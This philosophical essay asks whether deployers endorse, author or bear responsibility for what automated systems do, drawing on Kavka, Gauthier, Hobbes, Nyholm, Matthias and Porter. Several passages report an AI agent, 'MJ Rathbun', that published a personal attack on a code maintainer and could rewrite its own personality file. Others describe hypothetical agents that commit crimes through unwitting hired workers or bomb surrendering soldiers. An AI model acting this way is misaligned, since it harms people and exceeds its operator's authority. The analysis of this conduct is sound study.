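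On the practice view, rules define an activity. Nobody can strike out except in a game of baseball, and if a batter asked for a fourth strike because it would be best on this occasion, people would assume he was joking. A player who accepts the game has no other standard for deciding whether three strikes put him out. Similarly, if a retailer deploys a system to pick a prize winner at random from its customers, whoever it picks is the winner. The retailer cannot endorse the draw and also say that the wrong person won, so premise 3 is plausible here.

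The retailer's terms of sale may be a practice in this sense, but the system's policy is not. Whether the widow is due a refund depends on the terms and on the heater, not on what the system decides. Because the retailer endorses the terms, it has a reason to reject the refusal. Similarly, a legislator who supports criminal trials knows that courts will sometimes convict innocent people, but the law she supports calls for punishing only the guilty.

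Rawls's distinction does not let deployers excuse an action merely by calling it policy. He imagined an institution of "telishment", under which officials could frame an innocent man during a crime wave if they thought it would benefit society. Its defenders would have to justify giving officials that power, with few checks on its use and every citizen wondering who might be next, rather than just one occasion when it might do good. Similarly, a retailer that defends refusing gift claims as "our policy" has to justify a policy of refusing claims that it believes are mostly valid. It may be able to justify this as a temporary measure, but not as a fair way to treat gift recipients.

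### Devices that nobody wants to fire

The difference between endorsing a policy and endorsing an action is even clearer with threats. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, described a nation that can prevent a nuclear attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would be wrong because it would kill millions of innocent people. Kavka argued that the nation is still right to form the intention, because doing so will very probably prevent the attack and carries only a small risk of retaliation.

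This is possible because an intention can have what Kavka called "autonomous effects", which do not depend on anyone carrying it out. In the notation above, P(s) depends on π. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and retaliation would add 50. Without the threat, the chance of an attack is 20% and the expected harm is 20 units. With the threat, the chance falls to 1% and the expected harm, including retaliation, falls to 1.5 units. Threatening is a much better policy, although the retaliation it requires would do 50 units of harm for no benefit. Adding options to the menu wouldn't remove the conflict, because the threat works only if the retaliation is part of the policy.

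A good and rational person would struggle to form such an intention, knowing that there would be conclusive reasons not to act on it. Kavka thought they might have to corrupt themselves to succeed. They could also hand control to someone vengeful, or to a machine that retaliates automatically. Kavka pointed out that someone who seeks to form a deterrent intention accepts some risk of carrying out the threat, but may have "no desire at all to apply it". Similarly, the machine's owner can have good reason to install it and can endorse its policy as a deterrent, but still regard its firing as a catastrophe.

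A defender of premise 3 could reason in the opposite direction, from the action to the policy. Anthony Kenny and other philosophers hold that if retaliating would be wrong, forming the intention to retaliate is wrong too. The defender could add that anyone who cannot endorse the firing should not endorse the machine. For refunds, that would rule out both the system and the clerks, since each will refuse some valid claims.

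Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, agreed with Kavka that one can consistently approve of the policy and condemn the act, because they are different things. But he was harder on the people involved. He called an officer who sincerely intends to retaliate both a benefactor and a fiend, because the officer may have formed the intention to protect his country but is now ready to massacre people who have done him no harm.

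An owner can set a machine to retaliate without anyone becoming willing to retaliate. A system's policy can therefore reveal less about its deployer than the same policy would reveal about a person who had internalized it. That counts against treating the system's actions as expressions of the deployer's values. The owner is still responsible for putting innocent people at risk. If the owner has an off switch and time to use it, letting the machine fire is a new decision.

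### Gauthier's defence and Parfit's answer

David Gauthier gave the best-known argument that the merits of a policy carry over to the actions taken under it. In 1984 he claimed that anyone who accepts a deterrent policy "cannot consistently reject the actions" it requires. MacIntosh (1991), in *Retaliation Rationalized*, traces the argument to cases where a person does best by intending an action but not by performing it. Gauthier inferred that the intention is rational, and therefore that the action is too. Lewis replied that forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are separate acts, and that only the intention is right.

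Gauthier later changed his position. In *Assure and Threaten* (1994), he describes a farmer who can get a neighbour's help with the harvest only by sincerely assuring her that he will help with hers a week later. The farmer is about to retire to Florida, so by then he will gain nothing by helping. If he considers only the future effects of each act, he will not help. The neighbour will foresee this, and both will harvest alone. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has reason to keep his word, because giving the assurance and honouring it leaves him better off than if he had never given it.

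Gauthier then made the benefit of mutual help uncertain. Without the neighbour's help, the farmer's outcome is worth 5. Mutual help is worth 8 with a probability of 0.8 and nothing with a probability of 0.2, which averages 6.4, so the assurance is worth giving. If the farmer is unlucky, however, keeping his word brings him nothing, while breaking it would bring him 10. On Gauthier's earlier view, the farmer should keep his word because giving it was rational. By 1994, Gauthier thought the farmer should take into account that he now knows the assurance has left him worse off. The same reasoning counts against carrying out most failed threats, because doing so leaves a person worse off than if they had never made the threat. Gauthier accepted that this undermined his defence of nuclear deterrence.

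Gauthier did consider it rational to carry out some threats as part of a general policy. For example, a firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. One round of retaliation may lose money, but Gauthier considered it rational if the firm is still better off than it would have been without the policy. He made an exception for "apocalyptic" threats, where carrying out the threat would lose more than the whole policy could gain. MacIntosh (2022) describes the 1994 theory as allowing assurances but not threats, which is true of single threats but not of threats that belong to a beneficial policy.

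The refund system passes a test like this because a wrong refusal costs £50 and the policy saves £49,000 a month, so the retailer is better off with both than with neither. A rare disaster would fail the test. If the system dismissed a complaint about a heater that later burned down a block of flats, the loss could exceed everything the system had saved.

But Gauthier's argument is about actions that a policy commits someone to, and refusing the widow's claim isn't one of them. The farmer gets help because he is prepared to return it, and the firm deters its competitors because it is prepared to retaliate. The refund system doesn't save money by being prepared to refuse valid claims, and would save slightly more if it paid them.

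Parfit rejected Gauthier's inference even for actions that result directly from a useful disposition. He imagined sharing a desert island with someone who tries to enslave him by repeatedly threatening to set off a bomb. Parfit makes himself into a person who ignores threats, and the other person can see this. Then, in a momentary lapse, the other person threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit argued that it was rational to become someone who ignores threats, but that it would be irrational to ignore this one, because he would die to keep a coconut.

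Gauthier had replied that it is no longer rational to act on a disposition once it has proved harmful overall. In response, Parfit changed the story so that the disposition had once saved his life and was still beneficial on balance, and rescuers had just landed on the beach. Refusing to hand over the coconut would be no more sensible than before. The same reasoning applies to a manager who finds that the system refused to pay the widow and cites a year of savings as a reason to let the refusal stand. The savings are a good reason to keep the system, but she can keep it and still pay the widow.

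For Parfit, a policy's success depends on the intention or disposition, and the acts it leads to are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". Someone who thinks a policy is justified can agree that the situation should be one in which the side-effects occur, but "need not endorse, or welcome" them. This fits refund errors even better than threats, because the retailer would prefer a system that never made errors. However, Gauthier and Parfit were arguing about whether acts are rational, and people can consider an act rational without favouring it. Even if Gauthier were right, a defender of premise 3 would still have to show that the rationality of the acts implies endorsement of them.

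### Conditional endorsement and the cost of the whole

A defender of premise 3 can concede that the retailer does not favour each action on its own, but claim that it endorses each one conditionally, as the best decision the system could make with the information it had. This is true of some errors, such as paying a convincing claim that later turns out to be fraudulent. The retailer may well want the system to make the same decision again on the same evidence. But the retailer would reverse the refusal of a gift claim on the same evidence the system had, so it does not conditionally endorse refusing the widow's claim.

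The defender could also argue that every customer may have reason to agree in advance to whatever the system decides. Before anyone makes a claim, a typical customer should prefer the system, which gives her a 99% chance of a correct decision, to the clerks, who give her 97%. But a customer who knows she shops with gifts from her family in mind has no such reason, because System A will refuse every one of those claims.

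A more promising defence treats the errors as part of a package that the retailer chose as a whole. The retailer knew that the package included about 100 errors a month and judged it worth having. On this view, it endorses the widow's refusal as part of that package. This is partly right. The retailer cannot reasonably act surprised by the errors or leave customers to bear them, and it should set aside money to correct them. But a retailer that would be pleased to see the errors vanish only accepts them, and premise 4 requires endorsement.

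The retailer can disown the errors and still take credit for the 9,900 correct decisions, because only the correct ones do what it deployed the system to do, which is to pay valid claims and refuse invalid ones. It can therefore endorse the correct decisions as a class without reviewing each one. This is a reason to treat the two groups differently when deciding what the retailer endorses, but not when deciding who should pay for the mistakes.

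### Where the inference succeeds

Some merits of a policy also belong to each action under it. Every decision the refund system makes is quick, so if the retailer endorses the policy for its speed, it endorses each decision as a quick one, including the widow's refusal. Other merits belong only to the policy as a whole, such as the system's cost of £6,000 a month or its 99% accuracy. Endorsing the policy for those merits doesn't show whether the retailer endorses her refusal.

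Premise 3 therefore holds when the deployer favours a policy because of a feature that every action under it has. Suppose the retailer learns that a toy is dangerous and sets its website to block all orders for it. The retailer wants each order blocked, so it endorses each refusal to sell, even though it does not know who will try to buy the toy. The manager who chose a refund system to cheat customers likewise endorses each wrongful refusal.

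The inference also goes through for a short table of rules that the deployer has inspected in full, such as this one:

| Faulty? | Within thirty days? | Action | Manager's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Refund | The customer did not get what she paid for |
| Yes | No | Repair | The fault may be due to wear |
| No | Yes | Store credit | People may change their minds |
| No | No | Refuse | The customer has had long enough to decide |

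If a manager reads all four rows, is free to change any of them, and approves each for the reason given, she has endorsed every action in the table. She does not need to meet the customers, because she has already decided, for example, that a claim should fail when someone returns a perfectly good lamp after six weeks.

She endorses actions only as the rows describe them. A customer who spent those six weeks in hospital also falls under the last row, and the manager may never have thought about people like him. If she considered an exception for illness and rejected it, she endorses his refusal as well. The system also has to record the facts correctly. If it lists a broken lamp as sound, it will apply a rule she approved to a lamp the rule does not cover.

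Approving a short document doesn't mean endorsing every action it leaves open. The operator of MJ Rathbun could have read the whole personality file in a few minutes, but "Don't stand down" doesn't specify what an agent should do when a maintainer rejects its code. The agent could follow that line by submitting a better version, asking another maintainer for a second opinion or publishing an attack.

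Tables also soon become too long to inspect. A table covering two yes-or-no questions has four rows, but one covering twenty has 1,048,576. At ten seconds a row, a manager would need about 73 forty-hour weeks to read them all. She could instead check a random sample of a few hundred and get a good estimate of how often the policy is right. That may be reason enough to deploy the system, but she would not know which of the remaining rows she would have changed.

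## Whose action it is when a system acts for someone

Premise 4's opening claim, that endorsed actions are the endorser's own, is too broad. A retailer may approve of how a rival settles refund claims, and for reasons it accepts, but that doesn't make the rival's decisions the retailer's own. Something else has to connect the endorser to the action. A deployer has such a connection because it put the system to work. If that alone makes the system's actions the deployer's own, endorsement may add nothing.

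People often talk as if deploying a system implies endorsing each of its later actions. When a shop's automated system refuses a claim for a heater that never worked, the customer will say that the shop refused her claim, without first asking whether anyone there favoured refusing it.

### Authors and actors

The English philosopher Thomas Hobbes, in *Leviathan* (1651), explained this way of talking with terms from the theatre. An actor speaks and acts for someone else, the author, who owns those words and actions much as people own goods. Authority is the right to do an action. If an actor makes an agreement with authority, it binds the author as if the author had made it in person. Hobbes also holds that if an actor has promised to obey the author and breaks a law of nature, such as the rule of justice, on the author's command, then the author broke that law and the actor did not.

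Hobbes used this idea to defend absolute government. In his account, people escape a state of war by agreeing with one another to authorise all the actions of one ruler or assembly. Every subject, including those who voted for somebody else, is then the author of whatever the sovereign does. Subjects cannot accuse the sovereign of wronging them, because they would be accusing themselves. A rebel whom the sovereign kills is "author of his own punishment".

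Applied to deployers, this argument is stronger than the argument from endorsement. The rebel does not favour his execution and would stop it if he could, but Hobbes still counts it as his own act. Likewise, the retailer could show that it never endorsed refusing the widow's claim and still be the author of the refusal, because it authorised the system to decide claims. The objections to premises 2 and 3 do not apply to this argument, which requires only an authorisation and an action that falls under it.

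This account uses "own" in a weaker sense, since the rebel's execution expresses nothing that he values. Authorship in this sense determines whom an agreement binds and who may complain about an action, but it cannot establish attributability, the kind of responsibility for which premise 4 looked most plausible.

Hobbes also set limits, saying that an actor's agreements bind the author "so far-forth as is in their Commission, but no farther". People own everything their representative does only if they give authority "without stint". Otherwise they own only what they authorised. Hobbes thought the alternative to an unlimited sovereign was war, but few deployers have reason to give a refund system unlimited authority. His argument that subjects cannot complain about the sovereign doesn't carry over either, because it depends on their having authorised the sovereign themselves, and the widow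 authorised nothing.

It is also unclear whether a machine can be an actor. Hobbes wrote that an overseer can represent a bridge or a hospital, with authority from whoever owns or governs it, but that the bridge itself can never be an author. His chapter on representation does not cover the reverse case, in which a thing, such as a refund system, represents a person.

The same chapter describes the surety, a conditional author who undertakes to do something if another person fails to do it. A retailer that promises to pay every valid claim the system refuses is in much the same position. It guarantees the outcome without having to treat each refusal as its own action.

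### Proxies and surrogates

Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, sets out in more detail when one party's action counts as another's. When a spokesperson announces a company's policy, the company has announced it only if it authorised her, she accepted the role and keeps within its limits, and her audience recognises that she is speaking in that role. The arrangement depends on shared acceptance, just as a piece of paper is a $20 bill only because the people who use it treat it as one.

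Ludwig distinguishes acting through a proxy from acting intentionally. Suppose an investor gives someone a power of attorney and lets her choose the shares. The investor counts as buying and selling whatever she trades, and intentionally manages their investments through her, but does not intentionally buy those particular shares. If the same holds for the retailer, it refused the widow's claim but did not do so intentionally. The first half of premise 4 could then be true of that refusal even though premise 3 is false.

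However, a refund system cannot accept a role as a spokesperson can. Garcia-Godinez (2026) holds in *Proxy Responsibility* that a proxy must be an autonomous agent, not a mere instrument. A dog is not its owner's proxy, although the owner may have to pay for what it does. Ludwig also excludes representatives whom the represented person never authorised. When a court-appointed guardian sells a child's property, we say the guardian sold it, not that the child did.

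On these accounts, a simple refund system is more like a royal seal than a spokesperson. A sealed letter counts as the king's order because people accept the seal, and similarly, a refusal email counts as the retailer's refusal because the retailer and its customers accept that it announces decisions this way. The retailer can therefore act through the system even if the system is not its proxy.

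Johnson and Powers (2009), in *Computers as Surrogate Agents*, compare computer programs to lawyers, stockbrokers and performers' managers, who pursue a client's interests within a role. The client authorises a range of activities, supplies information and expects the agent to observe certain constraints. Someone who deploys a program does much the same. The comparison does not require the program to be intelligent or conscious.

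Johnson and Powers also point out limits to the comparison between a stockbroker and a computer program. A stockbroker often has a duty to gather and update information, while a program depends on its makers and users to arrange this. A client can also sue a stockbroker who is careless or oversteps her authority. Johnson and Powers therefore suggest developing standards of diligence and authority for computer agents, perhaps before anyone puts the agents into operation.

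### When a system exceeds its instructions

Suppose the retailer authorises its system to decide claims under the terms of sale and to pay up to £200 on each. The system wrongly refuses the widow's claim, promises a second customer £500, and accuses a third of fraud.

By the standards of both Hobbes and Ludwig, the retailer refused the widow, because the refusal falls within the system's authority. Authority to decide has to include authority to decide wrongly, just as the investor's trades include the ones that lose money. If the retailer could claim that it authorised only correct decisions, no error would ever be the retailer's, and customers could not rely on any decision until they had checked it.

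The £500 promise exceeds the limit, so it is not the retailer's. If a human clerk had made it, Hobbes would say it binds the clerk, because an actor who only pretends to have authority becomes the author. The system cannot owe anyone £500, so unless the law intervenes, the promise binds no one.

Whether the accusation of fraud is the retailer's action depends on how we describe it. In an example from Garcia-Godinez, a company tells a spokesperson to announce a policy in her own words, and she uses derogatory language. The company announced the policy, but it may not be the author of the insults. It can still be responsible for them as their owner, just as an employer bears the costs of an employee's negligence. (Hobbes treats owning and authoring an action as the same thing.) Similarly, the retailer informed the third customer of its decision without being the author of the accusation.

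MJ Rathbun's attack on Shambaugh is harder to attribute. The operator had told the agent to blog about its work, and whether that instruction covers the article depends on whether it is described as a post about rejected code or as a personal attack. "Everything else is fair game" comes close to granting unlimited authority, although the same file also included an instruction not to be an asshole. The agent more clearly fails Ludwig's conditions for being a proxy, because readers could not tell for whom it was acting. The operator may still be responsible for the attack on other grounds.

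Garcia-Godinez's account has a similar consequence. On this account, principals can authorise only what they have the right to do themselves, so a person who orders a killing has not killed by proxy. A system's worst actions are therefore the least likely to count as its deployer's. This is tolerable only because the person who gave the order can be guilty on other grounds.

The first half of premise 4 therefore needs to be reworded without mentioning endorsement: "An action is the deployer's own if the deployer authorised the system to act in that matter and the action stays within the limits they set."

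### Collaborators or instruments

The action might instead belong to the human and the machine together. *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) begins with two crashes in 2016. Google accepted some of the responsibility after one of its self-driving cars hit a bus. When a Tesla on autopilot hit a truck, killing the man inside the car, Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible".

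Nyholm distinguishes four levels of agency, each of which may be limited to certain tasks:

- Basic agency is pursuing a goal in a way that responds to the surroundings, as a robot does when it looks for objects of a certain shape and puts them in a bucket.
- Principled agency is pursuing a goal within rules, such as traffic laws.
- Supervised and deferential agency is doing so while an authority watches and can stop the agent or take over.
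- Responsible agency requires the ability to understand criticism, and to defend or change one's conduct in response.

A self-driving car and a small child both reach the third level. A child who plays with her toys while her parents watch is acting on her own. If she rakes leaves because a parent told her to, and the parent checks that she does it properly, the two are collaborating, even if she does most of the work. Nyholm compares the car to the child raking leaves, because other people set its goals. The supervisor is then responsible, just as we blame an adult who takes a child to rob a bank, even if the child holds the gun.

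The bank robbery also shows that one half of premise 4 can be true when the other is false. The adult is responsible for what the child does with the gun, but the child pointed it.

Nyholm grants that there may be a responsibility gap when people have lost control of a machine and cannot stop it. The retailer and MJ Rathbun's operator, by contrast, had the power to supervise and stop their systems. They made little use of it, but that hardly seems a reason to hold them less responsible than a watchful parent.

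Critics of this account reply that one machine can take part in several collaborations at once. A passenger chooses the destination and the car company decides how the car drives there, and the two may have different aims. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the car, who can best monitor it, whose preferences it follows and who understands how it works. The answers may differ. For the refund system, they might be the retailer, the vendor that trained it and a courier whose records it relies on. Even a complete list of the people involved would not show how to divide the blame among them. Nyholm considers such cases very difficult and leaves them open.

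A more basic objection is that human and machine are not collaborating at all. On Bratman's account of shared intention, two people go for a walk together only if each intends that they do so, their plans fit together, and both know all this. A self-driving car only has to reach the address to take its passenger home, and it can do that without intending that they travel together. On this view the car is an instrument, even if it is also a simple kind of agent, like a police dog. People who use dogs have to train them, control them and learn the risks. If a dog and an unpredictable machine each had a 5% chance of injuring a bystander, using one would be morally no different from using the other.

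Treating the system as an instrument is simpler. It explains why the retailer must test its system and look for errors, and it doesn't require assuming that the retailer and the system share a project. It also changes what the deployer has to justify. When a police dog bites a bystander, the handler has not bitten anyone, but she has to defend her decision to release the dog.

The retailer can still have refused the widow, because refusing is a different type of action from biting. Ludwig observes that many verbs apply only to whoever acts directly. You cannot butter your bread by having someone else butter it, and biting works the same way. But what counts as refusing a claim, announcing a policy or selling a house depends on what people accept as doing so, which lets a company refuse a claim through a machine. A system's decisions can therefore be the deployer's own actions more easily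 than the injuries it causes can. The attack on Shambaugh has elements of both types, since publishing a statement in someone's name requires that person's authority, but an article can hurt its target without anyone's authority.

### Whether the system has agency of its own

Some philosophers think that calling autonomous cars and weapons instruments understates their independence. In their view, such a system has its own agency, because people built it to decide without them. But it has no moral duties, because it cannot recognise a moral reason or care about getting a decision right. Being wrongly injured by one falls somewhere between simple bad luck, like being struck by lightning, and being hit by a careless driver. One suggestion is to recognise "autonomising" harm, which means setting up a system to decide whom to harm, as a third category alongside doing harm and allowing it. Autonomising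 harm would be as serious as doing it, but there would still be some difference between what the deployer does and what happens.

The suggestion explains why deployers feel both involved in a system's mistakes and distant from them. But it doesn't settle whether it is as bad for the retailer to refuse the widow by machine as to have a clerk refuse her. That still depends on what the retailer knew, controlled and authorised.

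Sarma (2026), in *Agency and Architectural Limits*, argues for the opposite view, that systems built on optimisation are not agents, including language models trained on human preferences. In Sarma's sense, an agent needs "normative standing", which means it must have some limits it will not trade for anything and must stop when it is about to cross one. Training on preferences turns every value into part of a single score. The system will give up accuracy worth 100 points for user satisfaction worth 101, and it refuses a request only when refusing scores best.

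Sarma concludes that humans are wholly responsible for following norms, and warns that they may not be able to do it. Staff who must check a system's output under tight quotas start looking only for the expected format, so nobody exercises judgement.

The warning is plausible whether or not the argument about agency succeeds. That argument moves too quickly from how developers train a system to how it works afterwards. A language model does not normally use its training score when it answers someone, and training might produce a mechanism that stops it regardless of what else is at stake. Natural selection favours reproduction, but people still have limits they will not trade for more children. Sarma replies that maximisation does not fully determine human thinking. Finding out whether maximisation fully determines what a trained network does requires studying the network.

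Part of the disagreement is about the word "agent", since Sarma's requirements are closest to Nyholm's highest level. Even if all the responsibility falls on humans, it may fall on the developer or vendor instead of the deployer.

### A thermostat, a letting agent and an AI agent

If the system is an agent in some sense, it might seem that its actions cannot also be the deployer's. Suppose a landlord with an empty flat sets a thermostat to 12 degrees so that the pipes don't freeze, and hires a letting agent to find a tenant for at least £1,200 a month.

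When a thermostat turns on the boiler at three in the morning, the landlord is heating the flat, and nobody would count the thermostat as a second agent. Yet the thermostat responds to its surroundings to reach a target, so it may come close to Nyholm's basic level. In *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) argues that such feedback is not enough for agency. It explains how a device reaches a target, but not how a system would judge which of several aims matters now, whether it has the authority to act, or whether it should ask or wait instead. Ferreira holds that an agent needs at least some perception, intent, sense of what matters, constraint and feedback.

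The letting agent has all of these. She compares applicants and decides how to advertise. When she signs up a tenant, the landlord has let the flat, but the letting agent has acted too. If both of them know that the boiler is dangerous and neither tells the tenant, both deserve blame, as Garcia-Godinez says of an owner and an estate agent who knowingly sell a defective property. The landlord's authorship is compatible with the letting agent's agency, and requires it if she is a proxy.

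Now suppose the landlord gives the same job to an AI agent. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) say that AI agents can exercise judgement, choosing among options and weighing trade-offs as earlier scripts could not. But they also call an agent "effectively the tool" that its user has chosen, like a web browser. Citing Hobbes, they argue that websites should normally admit an agent whose user is entitled to visit, because a delegate exercises the user's entitlement and needs none of its own. The two descriptions are compatible, since an agent can make many decisions for itself while using someone else's right of access.

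Pattison and colleagues apply this reasoning only while the agent stays within the scope and purposes its user has set, and within limits that would also bind the user. An agent that gathers training data for the company behind its model has overstepped, and the company that benefits is the obvious candidate for the real author. A real author is harder to identify for the attack on Shambaugh, which did nothing for the operator's stated aim of fixing scientific software. Pattison and colleagues also want agents to tell websites who authorised them, or at least that somebody did. This would partly meet Ludwig's condition that the audience recognise a proxy.

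Unlike the letting agent, the AI agent cannot compensate a tenant whom it misleads. It may be able to answer criticism, though, which the cars of 2017 could not. Nyholm denied that those cars were responsible agents partly because a car cannot discuss the reasons for its actions. MJ Rathbun at least produced such a discussion when it disputed the operator's responsibility, though Sarma would regard this as mimicry. If it was more than mimicry, the agent might share some of the blame, but the operator would be no less responsible, just as the landlord would be no less responsible if the letting agent also knew about the boiler.

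In Ferreira's account, a system can be an agent and still act for someone else. An agent is delegated if someone holds a mandate over it, meaning a revocable authorisation, and autonomous if nobody does. The mandate holder answers for a delegated agent's behaviour. Ownership is separate and includes the power to shut the agent down. The owner may be somebody else, as when a vendor runs an agent for a customer. If there is no mandate, the owner is responsible. MJ Rathbun's operator both gave the agent its work and kept it running. The operator could argue that the attack fell outside the mandate, but they still had the power to shut down the agent that carried it out.

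## Responsibility for actions that nobody endorsed

Premise 4 ends with the claim that people are responsible for the actions they endorse. This is mostly right when the action is also theirs. The manager who chose a refund system because it would cheat customers must answer for each customer it cheats, and the cheating expresses something she values. But people are not always to blame for actions they endorse. Suppose a laboratory wrongly reports that a safe toy is dangerous, and a manager with every reason to trust the report blocks all orders for it. She endorses each blocked order, and customers can ask her why she blocked theirs, but nobody should resent her because she has a good explanation.

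People can be responsible for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they did not endorse it. A driver who looks at her phone and hits a cyclist is to blame, although she did not favour hitting him. Likewise, someone may be responsible for refusing the widow's valid claim even though nobody favoured refusing it. It is harder to say who is responsible when everyone was careful and a machine still did harm, and some philosophers think that in certain cases nobody is.

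### The responsibility gap

Matthias (2004) introduced the term "responsibility gap" in a paper of the same name. He starts from the principle that we can justly hold people responsible only for what they control, which requires that they know the relevant facts and can choose between alternatives. The manufacturer of an ordinary machine passes control to the operator by explaining in the manual what the machine will do. A man who burns his house down while using a candle in the normal way is therefore responsible for the fire, though the manufacturer would be responsible if the candle exploded. Matthias argues that when a machine keeps learning while it works, neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do, so neither has enough control to be held responsible.

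One of Matthias's examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer did not choose the settings that caused the delay, because the lift had changed them itself. The delay was not a sign of bad workmanship either, since the lift had to try new things in order to adapt.

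In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. If a human pilot did this, it would be a war crime. As Nyholm summarizes the argument, the programmers could not predict or control the aircraft's decision, the commanding officer's orders did not determine it, and punishing the aircraft would be pointless because it cannot suffer.

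The two arguments share a structure, with G standing for "gap":

- G1. A person is responsible for a harm only if they could control and foresee it.
- G2. Automated systems cause some harms that no human could control or foresee.
- G3. The systems themselves cannot be responsible.
- G4. Somebody ought to be responsible for these harms.

The first three premises imply that nobody is responsible, and G4 makes this a gap. Without G4, the case would be like Matthias's example of a technician on Earth steering a vehicle on Mars. Radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, a sandstorm hides the ground, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Nobody is responsible, and society bears the loss. Sparrow argues that G4 holds in war because we owe it even to our enemies that someone can be held responsible for their deaths. He concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons. Matthias thinks society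 will not give up learning machines and will therefore have to change its moral practices and laws.

The refund system does not fit the argument well. System A refuses every gift claim, and the retailer could discover this by testing it on past claims. The retailer can foresee that claims like the widow's will fail, even though it cannot foresee that hers will. Matthias considers statistical knowledge of this kind useless for assigning responsibility, because knowing that 97% of lifts run close to their best does not rule out a mistake. But such knowledge is useful for deciding whether to install the lift and what to do for people it strands. Matthias partly concedes this in a note, allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warnings.

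MJ Rathbun fits better, since it could rewrite its own personality file. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a more serious possibility, in which a user gives an AI agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuit of it by hiring people online who do not know what their work is for. The user did not intend a crime, the workers are unaware of one, and the law does not treat the agent as capable of having a guilty mind.

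### Control over whether a system acts

Himmelreich (2019) rejects G2 as it applies to military commanders. He argues that the gap argument wrongly assumes they have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) gives a simple reason to agree: the commander could choose whether to activate the weapon.

That is real control, but it is crude. The retailer's manager has the same kind of control if she has only an off switch, because she can then stop the system from refusing the widow only by preventing the month's other 9,999 decisions. Such control cannot be enough on its own to make someone responsible. A burglar's parents could have prevented all his burglaries by never having children, and nobody holds them responsible for the burglaries for that reason.

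In an example from Nyholm, someone uses equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that they can neither predict nor control what it does. If it hurts somebody, the user is clearly responsible. Unlike the burglar's parents, the user knew of a particular danger and could easily have avoided it. G1 is therefore false if it requires foresight of the exact harm.

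Nyholm infers that unpredictability can threaten human responsibility only if it comes from significant autonomy in the machine. Sparrow could agree, since he says that mere randomness is not autonomy. He claims that an autonomous agent's actions come from its own ends, so nobody else can be responsible for them. But people can be responsible for what other autonomous people do. The letting agent's autonomy does not excuse a landlord who also knew about the dangerous boiler. It might help to excuse a landlord who had chosen the agent carefully and did not know about the danger, but the tenant could then blame the agent. If the agent is a machine, the tenant may be unable to blame it, and this is the strongest argument for a responsibility gap.

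Sætra, in *Confounding Complexity of Machine Action*, warns that letting unpredictability excuse designers would create a moral hazard. People take more risks when they do not bear the consequences, and designers might even make their systems less predictable on purpose. Matthias could reply that it is unjust to blame someone merely because blaming them is useful. But anyone who chose an unpredictable system to escape blame would deserve blame for that choice.

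### Tracing responsibility to an earlier choice

The user of the randomising device had no control when it did the damage, but did when they switched it on. Grounding responsibility for a later event in an earlier choice is called tracing. The usual example is a drunk driver who hits a child. She may have been too drunk to control the car, but she is responsible because of what she did while sober. Porter (2021), in *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, points out that such a driver does two things wrong: she gets drunk, which causes the loss of control, and she drives anyway. People who develop and deploy automated systems likewise decide how much to leave to the system, and then use it knowing that they will not be in control.

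In "The Trouble with Tracing" (2005), the philosopher Manuel Vargas objected that people often could not have foreseen the later event when they made the earlier choice. In one of his examples, a middle manager named Jeff dismisses some employees with great insensitivity because he is a jerk. He made himself one at fifteen, after noticing that jerks were popular with girls. Most of us would blame Jeff for how he treats the employees, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen dismissing them. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied in 2009 that Jeff only needed to be able to foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly.

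The same dispute arises over MJ Rathbun. Its operator may have been unable to foresee that it would research a volunteer's history and publish an attack on him. But it is easy to foresee that an agent with a blog and the instruction "Don't stand down" might insult someone. Tracing therefore depends on how broadly we describe the harm. That breadth needs some limit, because almost any activity, including having children, carries a foreseeable risk that something will go wrong.

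Under Porter's own principle, what a system does is as attributable to each of its principals as if they had done it personally, even if none of them foresaw it. The principals are everyone who takes part in the decision to delegate a task to the system, including the user who hands over the task, the regulators who approve the system for it and the developers who set the system's limits.

Porter bases the principle on three features of delegation: the principal starts the activity, the system takes a person's place in it, and the principal authorises the system to do so. Starting something is not enough, since someone who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. In one of Porter's examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. A resident called Tom expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and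 for no clear reason the combination makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. On Porter's principle, the home and the developers cannot avoid responsibility by saying that the robot did it.

Porter uses "attributable" to mean only that the principals are open to moral appraisal for the harm. Watson's narrower definition also requires the harm to express their values. The principals are blameworthy as well if they were negligent or if their purpose in delegating did not morally justify imposing the risk on other people. A home that delegates to spare its staff exhausting work, for example, has a better defence than one that delegates to look modern.

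The phrase "as if they had done it personally" is misleading if we use it to judge the principals. A clerk who refused the widow in person would have had her evidence in front of him, but the manager never saw it, so we should not judge the manager as if she had read and ignored it. Porter's principle also has less support when a system exceeds its authority, because one of the three features is then missing. The attack on Shambaugh may be such a case. If so, the principle has the least support where it is also most doubtful that the operator could foresee what the system would do.

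### Accepting responsibility in advance

Tracing is a way to look for a responsible person after the harm. *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare* (Champagne and Tonkens, 2015) proposes settling who is responsible beforehand. A person of sufficiently high standing would accept responsibility for whatever a military robot went on to do, even if only this agreement connected them to its actions, and would enjoy the prestige of their office in return. Champagne and Tonkens call this "blank check" responsibility. They agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for every action in a war, but think he overlooked this way of ensuring it.

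A person can accept responsibility in advance for whatever others do without endorsing everything they do. A general who accepts responsibility for all her troops' actions may have to answer for a massacre that she would have done anything to prevent. Accepting responsibility for an action means making a commitment to other people, and someone can do that out of duty or ambition while hating the action. It also takes more than accepting a risk, since a retailer can accept a 1% error rate without promising anyone that it will answer for the errors.

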